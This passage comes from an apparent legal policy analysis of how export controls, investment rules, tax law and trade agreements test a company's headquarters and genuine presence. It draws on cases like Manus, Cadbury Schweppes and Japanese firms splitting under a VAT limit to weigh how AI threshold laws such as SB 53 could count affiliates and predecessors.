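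BIS partly makes up for this by requiring checks on ownership. To show that it lacked knowledge, an exporter should obtain details of how the data center screens its customers. The screening should find out whether people or companies in the listed places directly or indirectly own or control any of them. BIS explained that it wanted to keep companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". (Megaspeed, a Singaporean data center company that began as part of a Chinese gaming group, is a prominent example of the kind of company that worries officials.)

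If a data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before going ahead. The duty therefore passes from the exporter to the data center and then to the customer, which usually knows its own shareholders. This arrangement is sensible, although a customer with something to hide may supply false information.

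An exporter that knows where a customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered may still not know what to do with that information. Suppose a Shenzhen group owns a laboratory in Singapore that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia. The laboratory is a covered company because its ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen. The group then distributes its shares in the laboratory to its own shareholders, all of whom live in China, so the laboratory no longer has a parent company. If the laboratory's executives work in Singapore, a literal reading of the headquarters test no longer covers it, although the same people still own it.

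The ownership check would reveal all this, but it governs what an exporter should find out, while the license requirement itself still refers to headquarters. Holland & Knight reads the provision on checks as apparently widening "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. That reading helps identify a parent if one of the Chinese shareholders is a company with enough votes to direct the laboratory. If 10,000 people each hold a few shares, there may be no parent on any reading.

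BIS could instead argue that the laboratory's headquarters never moved. If the group's founder still approves the budget and chooses the research from an office in Shenzhen, the Singapore office resembles the ones the Supreme Court warned about in *Hertz*. This argument addresses what BIS wants to know, but it requires evidence about who makes decisions, which a data center operator in Malaysia would struggle to collect. It also fails if the executives in Singapore do run the laboratory. The only remaining connection to China would then be the shareholders, which weakens the case for treating the laboratory as a Chinese company.

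The provision on checks doesn't seem to set a minimum stake either. A data center should ask whether a customer has Chinese owners, but a Chinese fund that owns 3 percent of a Canadian laboratory poses little of the risk that BIS described. Without a minimum, cautious exporters may refuse such customers anyway. The suspended Affiliates Rule at least set a threshold of 50 percent.

### When a company wants an American headquarters

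The same rule also uses headquarters location to exempt some shipments from a license requirement. BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk that somebody will pass them on to a prohibited user. The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States, but the supplier must then send BIS monthly reports.

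Two data center companies in Malaysia might each order 2,000 H100s. One belongs to a cloud company in Seattle and the other to a Malaysian family. Even if their buildings, staff and customers are similar, the destination triggers a license requirement only for the sale to the family's company. The reason is presumably that American officials can more easily investigate and punish a company whose managers are in the United States.

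The exemption covers only this requirement. WilmerHale notes that the control on renting out computing power has no exception for data centers that American companies run. The Seattle company's subsidiary still needs a license to rent 1,000 of its chips to a covered company, as any other company would.

The Malaysian family now has a reason to acquire an American headquarters. It could form a Delaware company to hold its shares and rent an office in Texas. If BIS followed *Hertz*, the office would not count as a headquarters unless the people who run the business moved there. If BIS accepted a registered address, the family could avoid needing a license by paying a few hundred dollars in filing fees. A loose definition of headquarters would help companies escape the control on Chinese customers and qualify for the American exemption. A single strict definition, based on where executives run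 the group, would address both problems.

BIS avoided the problem in one place by naming companies instead. Holland & Knight reports that the rule also requires licenses for chips going to the United Arab Emirates, unless the transaction involves only certain companies the government has already approved. A list is harder to game than a headquarters test, but officials have to examine each company and keep the list current.

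The location of a company's headquarters also affects chip designers. Factories need a license to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized", and a designer can be authorized only if it is headquartered in Taiwan or a country in one of two favored groups. Holland & Knight points to Israel as a notable example of a country in neither group. An Israeli designer therefore faces immediate disruption unless it already has approval, even if it poses no greater risk than a competitor in a favored country.

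### Location and money in the outbound investment rules

The Treasury applies a more complete version of this test to American investments in Chinese technology. Its outbound investment rules, in force since January 2, 2025, ban some investments and require investors to notify the Treasury of others. For AI, an investment's treatment depends on who the recipient is and how much compute it uses.

A company counts as Chinese if it was incorporated in China, Hong Kong or Macau, or has its headquarters or principal place of business there. A Cayman company with executives in Beijing is therefore covered, as is a Chinese-incorporated company that has moved its executives to Singapore. A company outside China also counts if Chinese persons together hold, directly or indirectly, at least 50 percent of its shares, its votes or its board's voting power.

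An investor may also have to treat a company as covered if that company holds an interest in, or controls by contract, a Chinese company that does the relevant AI work. This applies if the Chinese company accounts for more than 50 percent of the first company's revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses.

Suppose a holding company based in Singapore, with executives there and mostly American shareholders, owns a Beijing laboratory that trains models. The laboratory brings in 20 percent of the group's revenue but accounts for 60 percent of its operating expenses, because most of the engineers work there. A headquarters test alone would not cover the holding company, but the expense test does, because most of the work is still in Beijing. The drawback is that coverage can change with the group's spending. If the holding company starts a second research team in Singapore and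 Beijing's share of expenses falls to 45 percent, the company may no longer be covered.

The rules prohibit investment in a covered company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. If the system is below those thresholds but was trained with more than 10^23 operations, the investor must notify the Treasury. The rules can also cover systems for military or mass surveillance use at any level of compute. The compute thresholds apply to the system, so a Chinese corporate group gains little by dividing one training run among its subsidiaries.

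In December 2025 Congress wrote the program into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. Until then the program had rested on a 2023 executive order, which a later president could have revoked. The act added other countries, including Russia and Iran, and gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations. It did not immediately replace the existing thresholds.

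### Manus between three countries

Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent for tasks such as research and building websites, shows how quickly these tests can produce different results. Its Chinese founders developed the agent in China and launched it in March 2025. The American venture capital firm Benchmark soon led an investment of about $75 million. The Treasury reportedly asked whether the investment complied with the outbound rules. Manus built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so its investors could argue that, wherever its headquarters were, it was not developing the kind of AI system the rules covered.

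In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and some of its main engineers to Singapore and reportedly dismissed most of its staff in China. Under *Hertz*, this was much more than renting a bare office, because the people running the company moved too. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus for reportedly more than $2 billion and said no Chinese ownership would remain.

If the November 2026 rule had applied throughout, the same team could have had three different legal positions in under a year. While its headquarters were in China, it would have been a covered company. After it moved to Singapore, a literal reading of the headquarters test would no longer have covered it, but data centers would still have had to ask about its Chinese investors, and a supplier would have needed a license to send it chips there. As a subsidiary of Meta, it would have had an American ultimate parent, and the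 supplier would no longer have needed that license.

The Chinese government did not accept that Manus had left China. In January 2026 its commerce ministry announced a review of the sale that covered, among other issues, China's controls on technology exports. In April China's foreign investment review authority prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it. So a company can persuade American officials that its headquarters are in Singapore while the country where it developed its technology still claims authority over it.

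A look-back period could reduce the benefit of a hurried move before a large order of chips. A chip rule might, for example, treat a company as having its headquarters wherever its senior executives worked at any time in the previous two years. But this would also hold back founders who had really left China, taken their staff with them and found new owners, and American officials may want to encourage such departures.

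## Premises, staff and operating history as proof of a genuine business

Manus could pass a headquarters test within months because its leaders moved to Singapore. Passing would have been much harder if the test had also required three years of business there, a suitably large office and a mostly local staff. Tax, trade and investment officials already ask for this kind of evidence, sometimes with exact figures. But most of their tests are for companies that want to pass, and an AI developer may prefer to fail if passing would bring it under a new duty.

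### Hong Kong's service suppliers

The closest model for a corporate-presence test comes from the Closer Economic Partnership Arrangement (CEPA), a trade agreement between mainland China and Hong Kong. CEPA lets Hong Kong service companies enter the mainland market on easier terms than most foreign companies get. This gives outsiders a reason to set up shell companies in Hong Kong, so the two governments had to agree on which companies counted as genuine.

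The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Definition of “Service Supplier” and Related Requirements* (2015) contains the original criteria. A company must be incorporated in Hong Kong, hold a valid business registration certificate and have "substantive business operations" there. Apart from the type of service it offers, officials judge those operations by four things:

- **Operating history:** three years of business in Hong Kong, or five in construction, banking, insurance and a few other fields, with no minimum for real estate services.
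- **Tax:** payment of Hong Kong profits tax throughout that period.
- **Premises:** an owned or rented place of business, of a size that fits the scope and scale of the company's work.
- **Staff:** more than 50 percent of the people it employs in Hong Kong must be residents with no limit on their stay, or mainlanders who settled there on a One Way Permit.

The staff rule compares the number of local residents a company employs with its total staff in Hong Kong, not worldwide. A company with ten employees in Hong Kong, six of them residents, passes even if it has another 900 employees in Manila.

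Ownership matters little, since foreign investors can get the same benefits through a Hong Kong company. But if a firm from outside Hong Kong and the mainland buys more than half of a Hong Kong company, the company qualifies only after the buyer has owned that stake for at least a year. This prevents the buyer from relying immediately on an operating history that someone else built.

The agreement excludes "mail box" companies, representative offices and any company set up specifically to provide certain services to its parent. The last exclusion would matter for AI groups because it would cover a subsidiary that trains models only for its parent, even if that subsidiary had premises, 200 researchers and a long operating history.

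The company has to prove all this with audited accounts, tax returns, its lease and the return it files with the tax authority about its employees' pay. A representative also signs a statutory declaration, and willfully making a false one is a crime. A company that owed no profits tax because it made a loss can submit an official document confirming the loss. That would be important for AI laboratories, many of which lose money for years.

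### The end of the three-year rule

Most companies no longer need three years of operating history. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Second Agreement Concerning Amendment to the Agreement on Trade in Services*, signed on October 9, 2024 and in effect since March 1, 2025, removed the general minimum. The department's *Application Procedures for Hong Kong Service Supplier (HKSS) Certificate* lists the few fields that still have one: three years for legal services, and five for construction, insurance, airport ground services and third-party shipping agencies. Banks, which used to need five years, are not on the list.

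The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Mainland and Hong Kong Closer Economic Partnership Arrangement (CEPA) Frequently Asked Questions* says the change lets start-ups get the benefits sooner and gives foreign companies and skilled workers more reason to come to Hong Kong. The government announcement *New trade in services pact signed* (2024) gives the same reasons. The old rule kept out genuine new businesses as well as shell companies, because both may be only a few weeks old. Neither document claims that the rule was bad at catching sh
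ell companies.

Officials still require a start-up to provide audited accounts, tax documents and a lease for its latest year, so it probably has to exist long enough to have accounts that can be audited. The certificate expires after two years unless the company renews it.

A minimum age would be harder to use in an AI threshold law. If only companies with three years of operations owed duties, every new laboratory would be exempt. If a company needed three years of operations to count as separate from a group, an independent start-up would also fail the test, even though it has no parent whose figures a regulator could add to its own.

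### Cadbury Schweppes in Dublin

After the dispute in the European Court of Justice's *Cadbury Schweppes and Cadbury Schweppes Overseas* (2006), European tax authorities had to decide what counted as a genuine subsidiary. The case concerned two finance subsidiaries that the British confectioner had set up in Dublin, where they paid tax at 10 percent. British rules on controlled foreign companies let the tax authority tax a British parent on profits that its foreign subsidiaries made in low-tax countries. Cadbury objected that EU law gave it the right to establish businesses in other member states.

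The European Court of Justice allowed Britain to apply its rules only to "wholly artificial" arrangements for escaping tax. Wanting to pay less tax did not by itself make an arrangement artificial. There also had to be objective evidence, which third parties could check, that the subsidiary was not an actual establishment carrying on genuine business. The judges pointed in particular to its premises, staff and equipment. According to Just Food's *ECJ rules in favour of Cadbury in tax case*, they gave "letter-box" and "front" companies as examples of artificial arrangements.

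Philippe Léger, the advocate general who advised the judges, had proposed a slightly different test based on the subsidiary's physical presence, whether its activity was genuine, and how much economic value that activity had for the parent and the rest of the group. The CFO's *ECJ ruling supports use of CFCs* calls the value question the most complicated of the three.

This approach has an advantage for AI law, because officials don't need to find out why a group set up a subsidiary. But if a group created a laboratory purely to stay below a threshold and gave it 200 researchers and a building, the laboratory would still be genuine under *Cadbury Schweppes*.

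A genuine business can still be controlled by another company. The British rules applied only to foreign companies under British control, so control was established before the question of premises arose. Proof that the Dublin companies were genuine could protect Cadbury from a tax charge, but they would still be its subsidiaries.

### A quarter of the group in one country

US tax law has a much more exact test for inversions, in which an American company puts a new foreign parent above itself to reduce its taxes while its old shareholders still own most of the business. The IRS's *Substantial Business Activities* (2015) explains that special rules apply if the old shareholders hold at least 60 percent of the foreign parent and the group lacks substantial business activities in the parent's country.

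The tax consequences of failing the test depend on how large a stake the old shareholders keep. If they keep between 60 and 80 percent, the American company loses, for ten years, some ways of reducing its tax on gains from property it moves to the foreign side, according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS holds ground in substantial business activity regs*. If they keep 80 percent or more, US tax law generally treats the foreign parent as an American company, so the inversion achieves very little.

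To have substantial activities in a country, the group needs at least 25 percent of its employees, employee pay, tangible assets and income there, with each measured separately. The Treasury and the IRS rejected commenters' suggestion that a group should pass if it reached 25 percent on two of the three main measures (employees, assets and income) and averaged at least 25 percent across all three. Under that proposal, a group with 40 percent of its employees and assets in Ireland but only 10 percent of its income there would have passed, with an average of 30 percent.

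The detailed rules make the percentages harder to manipulate. An employee counts as based in a country only if they spend more time working there than in any other country during a one-year testing period. Income generally counts only if it comes from unrelated customers in the ordinary course of business, so a group can't create Irish income by having one subsidiary invoice another.

Employees moved to a country mainly to pass the test don't count toward that country's share either. Suppose a group has 1,000 employees, 300 of them in Ireland, and it moved 100 of them there mainly to pass the test. The IRS leaves those 100 out of the Irish figure but keeps them in the total, so the group has 200 out of 1,000, or 20 percent, and fails. The same adjustment applies to employees the group already plans to move away after the deal.

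From 2009 to 2012, before it adopted a fixed percentage, the IRS considered all the facts and circumstances of each group. It kept the 25 percent rule in 2015 because the rule had proved easier to administer and gave companies more certainty. Several commenters objected that a global business may not have a quarter of its activity in any one country. A laboratory with 20 percent of its staff in each of five countries would fail this test in every country. That may be acceptable when the penalty is a tax bill, but it would be absurd for such a laboratory to fall outside every country's AI law.

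### Island companies and the EU's shell proposal

The Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands, Jersey and several other low-tax places introduced economic-substance laws in 2019, under pressure from the EU. The Cayman law covers specified kinds of business, such as banking, insurance, financing and intellectual property. A company in one of these businesses must carry out its core income-generating work on the islands, direct it from there, and have adequate spending, premises and qualified staff there.

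The law sets no fixed number for "adequate", so a company with $100 million in income needs more than one with $1 million. This is fairer than a flat minimum but much less predictable. A company can also hire a local service provider to do the work, as long as it can supervise that work. A holding company that only owns shares faces a lighter test, which it may be able to meet through the firm that provides its registered office. The Cayman parent of an AI group could therefore pass with no employees of its own.

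The European Commission proposed a more detailed test in its draft Unshell directive of December 2021. Officials would first identify companies that earned mostly passive income, such as interest or royalties, did so mainly across borders, and had outsourced their daily management. Each of these companies would then report whether it had its own premises, an active EU bank account, and either a suitable local director or a mostly local staff.

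If a company lacked any of the three, tax authorities would presume it was a shell, and it would lose certain tax benefits unless it proved otherwise. A company with at least five full-time employees of its own working on the income in question was exempt.

EU governments stopped negotiating the directive in June 2025, largely because they thought it overlapped with existing reporting rules, and the Commission has since withdrawn it. The directive's two steps would still be useful in an AI law. A regulator has no reason to inspect the premises of every subsidiary in a large technology group, but it could look closely at any company that says it trained a frontier model and has outsourced its management to a sister company.

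### An office in Riga and an address in Reno

Investment treaties let a foreign investor bring a claim against a government before an arbitration tribunal. Many also let the government refuse protection to a company that is owned or controlled from outside its home country and has no substantial business activities there. Two tribunals reached opposite results on how much business is enough.

AMTO was a Latvian company that had bought shares in a Ukrainian contractor at a nuclear power plant. The plant's state-owned operator didn't pay the contractor what it owed, and AMTO brought a claim against Ukraine. A Russian national controlled AMTO through a company and a foundation in Liechtenstein. Ukraine argued that AMTO had no real business in Latvia.

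AMTO had rented an office in Riga since September 2000 and employed two people full-time. It paid income tax and social insurance, but no value-added tax. Its bank statement showed only the total transactions in each currency, not everyday business payments. In March 2008 the tribunal nevertheless decided that this was enough, because it interpreted "substantial" to mean that the business had substance, not that it was large, and AMTO managed its investments from the Riga office.

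The claimant in the other case, Pac Rim Cayman, belonged to a Canadian company that wanted to mine gold in El Salvador. Canada was not a party to the trade agreement between the United States and Central American countries. In December 2007 the group moved Pac Rim Cayman's registration from the Cayman Islands to Nevada, which made it an American company. Pac Rim Cayman later brought a claim under the agreement.

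In the *Decision on the Respondent's Jurisdictional Objections* (2012), a tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration center, called Pac Rim Cayman "more akin to a shell". Its corporate group had a real business in Nevada, where the group's chief executive had worked since 1997 alongside its senior geologists, but the tribunal refused to count activities that belonged to other companies in the group. The chief executive had testified that Pac Rim Cayman had no employees, office space or bank account in its Cayman years, and the tribunal found no material difference after the company moved to Nevada.

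The tribunal accepted that an ordinary holding company might pass the test, since it usually has a board that keeps minutes, a continuous physical presence and a bank account. Pac Rim Cayman's subsidiaries did business in El Salvador, not the United States, so their work did not connect it to Nevada either.

The two results are consistent, but they show how much depends on which company in a group formally has the staff and premises. Pac Rim's group was much more active in Nevada than AMTO was in Riga. Pac Rim Cayman would have had a far better case if the geologists and their office had belonged to it instead of a sister company. An AI group also chooses which of its companies employs the researchers and signs the lease.

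The tribunal's refusal to combine the companies hurt the group in this case, because the group wanted to show more activity. Under an AI threshold law, the same refusal would help the group, because each company's revenue would be counted separately. A laboratory's lawyers would be misusing the tribunal's reasoning if they cited it for that purpose, since the treaty test concerned one company's activities, while a revenue threshold such as SB 53's expressly includes affiliates.

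Both tribunals also expected the government to prove that the company lacked a real business, although the AMTO tribunal recognized that the company knew far more about its own activities. A tribunal could instead count a company's refusal to produce documents against it. An AI regulator without the power to demand those documents would be in a weaker position, so a legislature should probably require the developer to prove its own presence, as Hong Kong does.

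Passing the test didn't guarantee a win. *Pac Rim v. El Salvador*, from the sustainable development think tank IISD, reports that Pac Rim's remaining claims went ahead under El Salvador's own investment law and all failed. The company had asked for over $314 million and had to pay $8 million toward El Salvador's costs. AMTO also lost every claim, according to IISD.

### New laboratories with no sales

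Operating history causes a different problem in AI law, because a laboratory can spend billions before it sells anything. In September 2024 Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, raised $1 billion with about ten employees and no product. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded, raised about $2 billion in mid-2025 before releasing a product.

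A hypothetical independent laboratory opens in February 2027 with $3 billion from investors. It trains a model using more than 10^26 operations by November, starts selling access in January 2028 and earns $900 million that year. Because SB 53 looks at the preceding year's revenue, the laboratory's revenue counts as zero throughout 2027 and 2028. It becomes a large frontier developer only on January 1, 2029, and until then it has only the law's lighter duties.

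This delay has some justification. A company can know its status on January 1 from last year's revenue, whereas a test based on current revenue could change its duties partway through the year. A look-back also keeps a small firm from having to hire compliance staff because of one unexpectedly good month. But those reasons apply to companies with little money, not to the hypothetical laboratory, which has $3 billion.

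Some laws adjust their size tests for new businesses. Section 448 of the US tax code, which allows small businesses to use simpler accounting, scales up revenue from a tax year shorter than 12 months to an annual figure. A shop that took in $9 million in a first tax year of three months counts as having taken in $36 million. The EU's definition of small and medium-sized enterprises lets a new firm without approved accounts use a good-faith estimate made during the year.

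Neither adjustment covers a laboratory with no sales. Annualizing three months of zero revenue still gives zero, and the laboratory might honestly estimate that it will have no income. A legislature would have to count something else, such as money raised, money spent on research, or the planned spending in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition.

Money raised is easy to find in a new company's accounts, but it's a rough measure. A laboratory might raise $3 billion and spend it over six years, while an established company might fund the same work from profits and raise nothing. Planned spending is a better measure, although the laboratory writes the plan itself. A combined rule could use the higher of last year's research spending and the amount already committed for this year. A signed contract for $800 million of computing would then count even if the laboratory had not yet used any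 of that computing.

### A business that moves into a new company

A look-back also gives an established business a reason to move into a new company. Suppose laboratory L earns $800 million in 2027. On January 2, 2028, its owners move its staff, chips and models into a new company, N, and dissolve L. N had no revenue in 2027. SB 53's definition adds the revenue of affiliates but doesn't mention predecessors, and L, having been dissolved, is no longer an affiliate.

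A regulator could argue that L's revenue should still count because the same owners controlled both companies, but writing this into the law would be safer. Section 448 does so by making every reference to a company include its predecessor. Under that rule, N's revenue for 2027 would be $800 million.

American unemployment insurance shows why legislators need such rules. States set an employer's tax rate partly by how often its former workers have claimed benefits. Some employers with bad records moved their workers into new companies, which began with clean records and lower rates. The SUTA Dumping Prevention Act of 2004 (SUTA refers to state unemployment taxes) required states to transfer the old record along with the business if both companies had substantially the same ownership, management or control. It also required states to stop people from buying a business mainly to get its low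 rate.

Hong Kong's original rule for banks was milder. Most banks needed five years of operation, but a bank that had operated as a branch for two years and then as a local company for three could also qualify. The agreement thus let a bank count years from before it took its current legal form.

Common ownership isn't always necessary. In *Fall River Dyeing & Finishing Corp. v. NLRB* (1987), a new company had bought a closed textile plant's premises and equipment and reopened the business about seven months later. Most of its workers came from the old company. The US Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the new company had to bargain with their union, because the workers had much the same jobs in what was essentially the same business.

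An AI law could use similar evidence, but it would need to be stricter about what must move to the new company. Forty researchers who leave a large laboratory and found their own are not carrying on its business merely because they used to work there. If the large laboratory's revenue were attributed to their new company, it would count as large from the day it was founded. N is different because it also received L's models and chips. A sensible rule would require a transfer of the business itself and treat the share of staff who moved as supporting evidence.

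Even then, the revenue may need to be divided. If N takes over only L's language model, which brought in $300 million, and an unrelated buyer takes the rest, it would be odd to attribute all $800 million to each of them. The law could instead attribute to each the revenue from the part it took over, as the unemployment rule does with an employer's record.

### When presence brings a duty instead of a benefit

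The main objection to a corporate-presence test in AI law is that companies would have the wrong incentives. Hong Kong firms show officials their leases and payrolls because they want access to the mainland. AMTO wanted treaty protection, and Cadbury wanted to avoid a tax charge. An AI developer that proved its presence would have to publish risk plans and pay for audits. It might hide its presence, or fill a dependent subsidiary with staff so that the subsidiary seemed independent.

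Companies reduce their physical presence when it costs them money. Until 2018, a US state could require a retailer to collect sales tax only if the retailer had a physical presence there. Online retailers therefore had a reason to keep offices and warehouses out of states where they had many customers. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Supreme Court abandoned this requirement and called it a "judicially created tax shelter". The South Dakota law applied to sellers with more than $100,000 in sales or at least 200 transactions in the state each year.

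That history is a good reason not to make an AI law's territorial reach depend on whether a company has a local office. California, New York and Illinois have not made the reach of their laws depend on one.

It is harder to deal with the risk that a subsidiary looks more independent than it is. Suppose a law treated a subsidiary as separate from its group whenever the subsidiary had real premises and staff. Two employees and a rented office might be enough by AMTO's standard. The group could then keep billions in revenue out of the subsidiary's total by spending perhaps half a million dollars a year.

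This incentive is less unusual than the objection suggests. Companies planning an inversion also wanted to show a large presence in a foreign country to escape an American rule, and the IRS responded by not counting employees who moved there for that purpose. So officials have experience with companies that inflate their presence. But the IRS's method would not solve the AI problem, because a parent can still control a genuine subsidiary.

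A better solution is to make the test work in only one direction. The law would add up affiliates' revenue on the basis of control, regardless of their premises or staff. Premises and staff would matter only when the company that claims to have trained a model has almost none of either. The duty would then pass to the company that employed the people who did the work. If a subsidiary had no researchers but its parent had 300 of them working on the model, the parent would have to publish the plan.

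Tax law on controlled foreign companies already has a similar structure. If a subsidiary is only a letter-box, the tax authority can tax the parent on the subsidiary's profits. Under an AI rule of this kind, a group would gain nothing by adding staff to a subsidiary, and removing them would only move the duty to a richer company.

The rule has a weakness when an unaffiliated contractor did the work. Shifting the duty to the contractor would be right if it designed and ran the whole project, but wrong if it only followed the developer's detailed instructions. The regulator would therefore need evidence about who made the decisions.

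A regulator could also rely on records that a company made for another purpose. For example, a developer that wants to look small to an AI regulator may have claimed the US research tax credit, which gives it a reason to report more research spending. The credit covers researchers' wages and the cost of renting computers for research. A developer that reported $400 million in such costs to the IRS would have trouble convincing an AI regulator that it did hardly any research. The IRS generally can't share tax returns with other agencies, so the AI law would have to require the developer to hand over a copy. The credit also excludes research done abroad.

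### Few employees and rented chips

Even an accurate count of staff and premises can give the wrong impression of a frontier laboratory such as Safe Superintelligence, with its ten employees. Unshell's exemption for companies with five full-time employees might make sense for a finance subsidiary, but five researchers with a large enough budget could direct a substantial training run.

A laboratory wouldn't need much floor space to perform 10^26 operations, because it could rent chips in a cloud company's building in another country and might have no equipment of its own except laptops. The work would take about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed, so about 42,000 chips could finish it in ten weeks. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, it would cost about $175 million.

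A test that counts employees also needs a rule for contractors. The IRS leaves independent contractors out of its inversion test because they often work with a company only temporarily, and because deciding which of them do core work would be too complicated. Leaving contractors out of an AI developer's headcount could omit the team that runs its training cluster, while including all of them could add thousands of people who rate chatbot answers for a few hours a week.

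Pay is more informative than head count. Suppose a laboratory has 20 researchers in Zurich who earn $2 million each and 80 employees in the United States who earn $250,000 each. Switzerland has only 20 percent of the staff but 67 percent of the pay ($40 million of $60 million). The laboratory would fail the IRS's head-count test for Switzerland even though most of its payroll is there.

A test for AI developers could replace the usual indicators with measures that are closer to the work:

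| Usual indicator | Problem for an AI laboratory | What to count instead |
|---|---|---|
| Premises and equipment | The chips may be in somebody else's building | Operations performed for the company, on owned or rented chips |
| Number of employees | A few researchers can direct a huge run | Pay of the people who design and run the training, including core contractors |
| Years in business | A new company can have billions of dollars or an old company's models | Committed research spending, and any predecessor's record |
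| Profits tax | Many laboratories make losses | Total research spending |

Regulators should count compute in operations or chip-hours instead of dollars, at least within a corporate group. If a sister company rents out its chips for ten cents an hour, the bill for the same training run falls from $175 million to $7 million. Dollar figures would be more reliable when the supplier is an unrelated cloud company, and the regulator could also compare the supplier's invoices with the developer's records.

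Pay has a similar problem. A start-up may give its researchers modest salaries and shares that later become worth millions. A regulator could value the shares when the company grants them, but valuing a private company is partly guesswork. Pay is therefore unsuitable as a precise threshold. It is more useful for identifying which company in a group has the people who know how to train the model.

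None of these measures alone shows who was in charge. To find that out, a regulator would need the training plan, the cloud contract and the access records for the chips. These can show who chose the model's design, who started the run, who had the power to stop it, and where the finished model went. A group can quickly move its researchers onto another company's payroll, but it can't change these facts without changing how it runs the project.

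## Evidence that firms split to stay below thresholds

Moving researchers onto a sister company's payroll is easy, but few groups may do it just to avoid a legal duty. The best evidence on whether firms split this way comes from tax and merger law, where economists have compared large numbers of firms or deals before and after a threshold appeared or moved. An unusually large number of firms just below a threshold could mean that larger businesses split, but it could also mean that firms stopped growing or understated their size. A rule that adds up affiliates' figures addresses only the first of these possibilities.

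### Japan's 500 million yen limit

Japan introduced a value-added tax (VAT) of 3 percent in April 1989. Under the ordinary rules, a company charged its customers the tax, subtracted the tax it had paid its suppliers, and sent the government the difference. To spare small companies the work of adding up the tax on their purchases, legislators let those with annual sales below 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) use a simplified scheme. In most industries, these companies could assume that their taxed purchases were 80 percent of their sales, so they paid 0.6 percent of sales.

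The scheme was a hidden subsidy for any company whose purchases were really lower than that. The yearly benefit was

B = 0.03 × s × (v − 0.2),

where s is the company's sales and v is its value added as a share of sales. A manufacturer with sales just under 500 million yen and a typical v of 0.35 would owe about 5.25 million yen under the ordinary rules and 3 million under the scheme, a saving of 2.25 million yen, or $15,000. A company with sales just under 1 billion yen saved nothing, but if it divided itself into two equal companies, they would save 4.5 million yen a year between them.

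Onji (2009), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, found that companies clustered just below the limit after the tax began. Onji suggests that large firms were posing as several small ones by turning their divisions into separate companies.

In an earlier working paper with the same title, Onji (2006) gives more detailed figures from a survey of about 14,800 publicly traded Japanese companies and their domestic subsidiaries each year. Between fiscal years 1988 and 1990, the share of companies with sales right at the limit rose by 12.4 percent. The share with sales between 570 million and 990 million yen fell. These companies had the most to gain from splitting, because a single split could bring all their sales under the limit.

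The economy was also changing quickly in those years, so Onji reweighted the 1990 companies to match the 1988 companies' mix of industries, regions, ages and workforce sizes. About 95 percent of the increase at the limit remained. The same comparison for 1998 and 2000, when there was no longer a limit at 500 million yen, showed no significant change.

The result depends on how finely the analysis divides companies by size. In the main version, the increase in the share of companies between 400 million and 500 million yen was significant only at the 10 percent level. The increase was stronger with narrower size bands and disappeared with very wide ones.

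### New companies at old addresses

Clustering alone can't show that any firm split, so Onji also looked at 7,619 subsidiaries that 1,842 parent companies founded between 1985 and 1998. Because Japan was in a boom when the tax began and groups were founding companies for many reasons, Onji measured how likely a new subsidiary was to be small rather than how many were founded.

Subsidiaries founded just after the tax began were 7.3 percent more likely to be small than those founded before anyone expected it. Onji estimates from this that tax avoidance accounted for 10.7 percent of the companies founded between July 1988 and March 1991. A second method gives 12.7 percent. Both figures are inferred from the pattern of sizes, since nobody asked the groups why they had founded the companies.

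A saving of $10,000 to $25,000 a year per company was apparently enough to make groups split. The response was clear among groups with smaller parents but not statistically significant among those with larger ones. Most of the splitting happened within a year and a half of the tax taking effect. It then slowed before the government cut the benefit, probably because groups had already separated the easiest divisions. Groups often split off their transport divisions.

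The data include a trucking group headed by S-Line, which had 41 subsidiaries in 1991. In November 1988, as the tax bill was passing the lower house of parliament, the group founded a company with the same representative, telephone number and address as one of its delivery subsidiaries. The two companies had combined sales of 529 million yen that fiscal year. If the new company had been part of the delivery subsidiary, as Onji assumes, the subsidiary would have exceeded the limit by 29 million yen without the split. The group founded a third company in 1990 and merged it into the delivery subsidiary in 1994, after the benefit had shrunk. Onji estimates that the three companies saved 14 million yen, about $93,000, from 1989 to 1991.

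Anyone who looked at the new company's premises would immediately have had questions. Its ownership revealed less, because companies in the group held less than half of its voting shares. Japanese law treated some split companies as one, but mainly those founded with property instead of cash, so a group could easily avoid the rule. Onji therefore estimated how groups behave when the law against splitting is weak.

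Splitting cost the Japanese government about 22 billion yen ($152 million) in 1990, only 3.4 percent of what it lost through its special treatment of small businesses. The government could perhaps tolerate that. A regulator worried about catastrophic risk has less reason to accept missing a small percentage of developers, because one of them may have the most dangerous model.

### Staying small and understating size

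British businesses must register for VAT when their annual turnover passes a threshold, now £90,000. Using tax records from 2004 to 2014, Liu, Lockwood and colleagues found in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* that an unusually large number of firms report turnover just below the threshold. Yet almost half of the firms below the threshold register voluntarily.

A business registered for VAT can reclaim the VAT it pays its suppliers, and its business customers can reclaim the VAT it charges them. A small manufacturer that buys a lot of materials and sells to other companies may therefore want to register. A hairdresser buys little and has customers who can't reclaim VAT, so registering would mean raising prices or earning less.

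An AI developer might likewise accept a duty it could avoid if its corporate customers preferred to buy from companies that publish safety plans, so a developer just below a threshold is not necessarily trying to stay there.

*VAT notches, voluntary registration and bunching* (Liu and Lockwood, 2016), an earlier version of the British study, reports suggestive evidence that firms bunch below the threshold by under-reporting sales. A hairdresser, for example, can stay below it by leaving some cash out of the accounts, without turning away customers or forming a second company. A rule on affiliates would not prevent this kind of under-reporting, but an audit might. The same is true when an AI developer understates its training compute.

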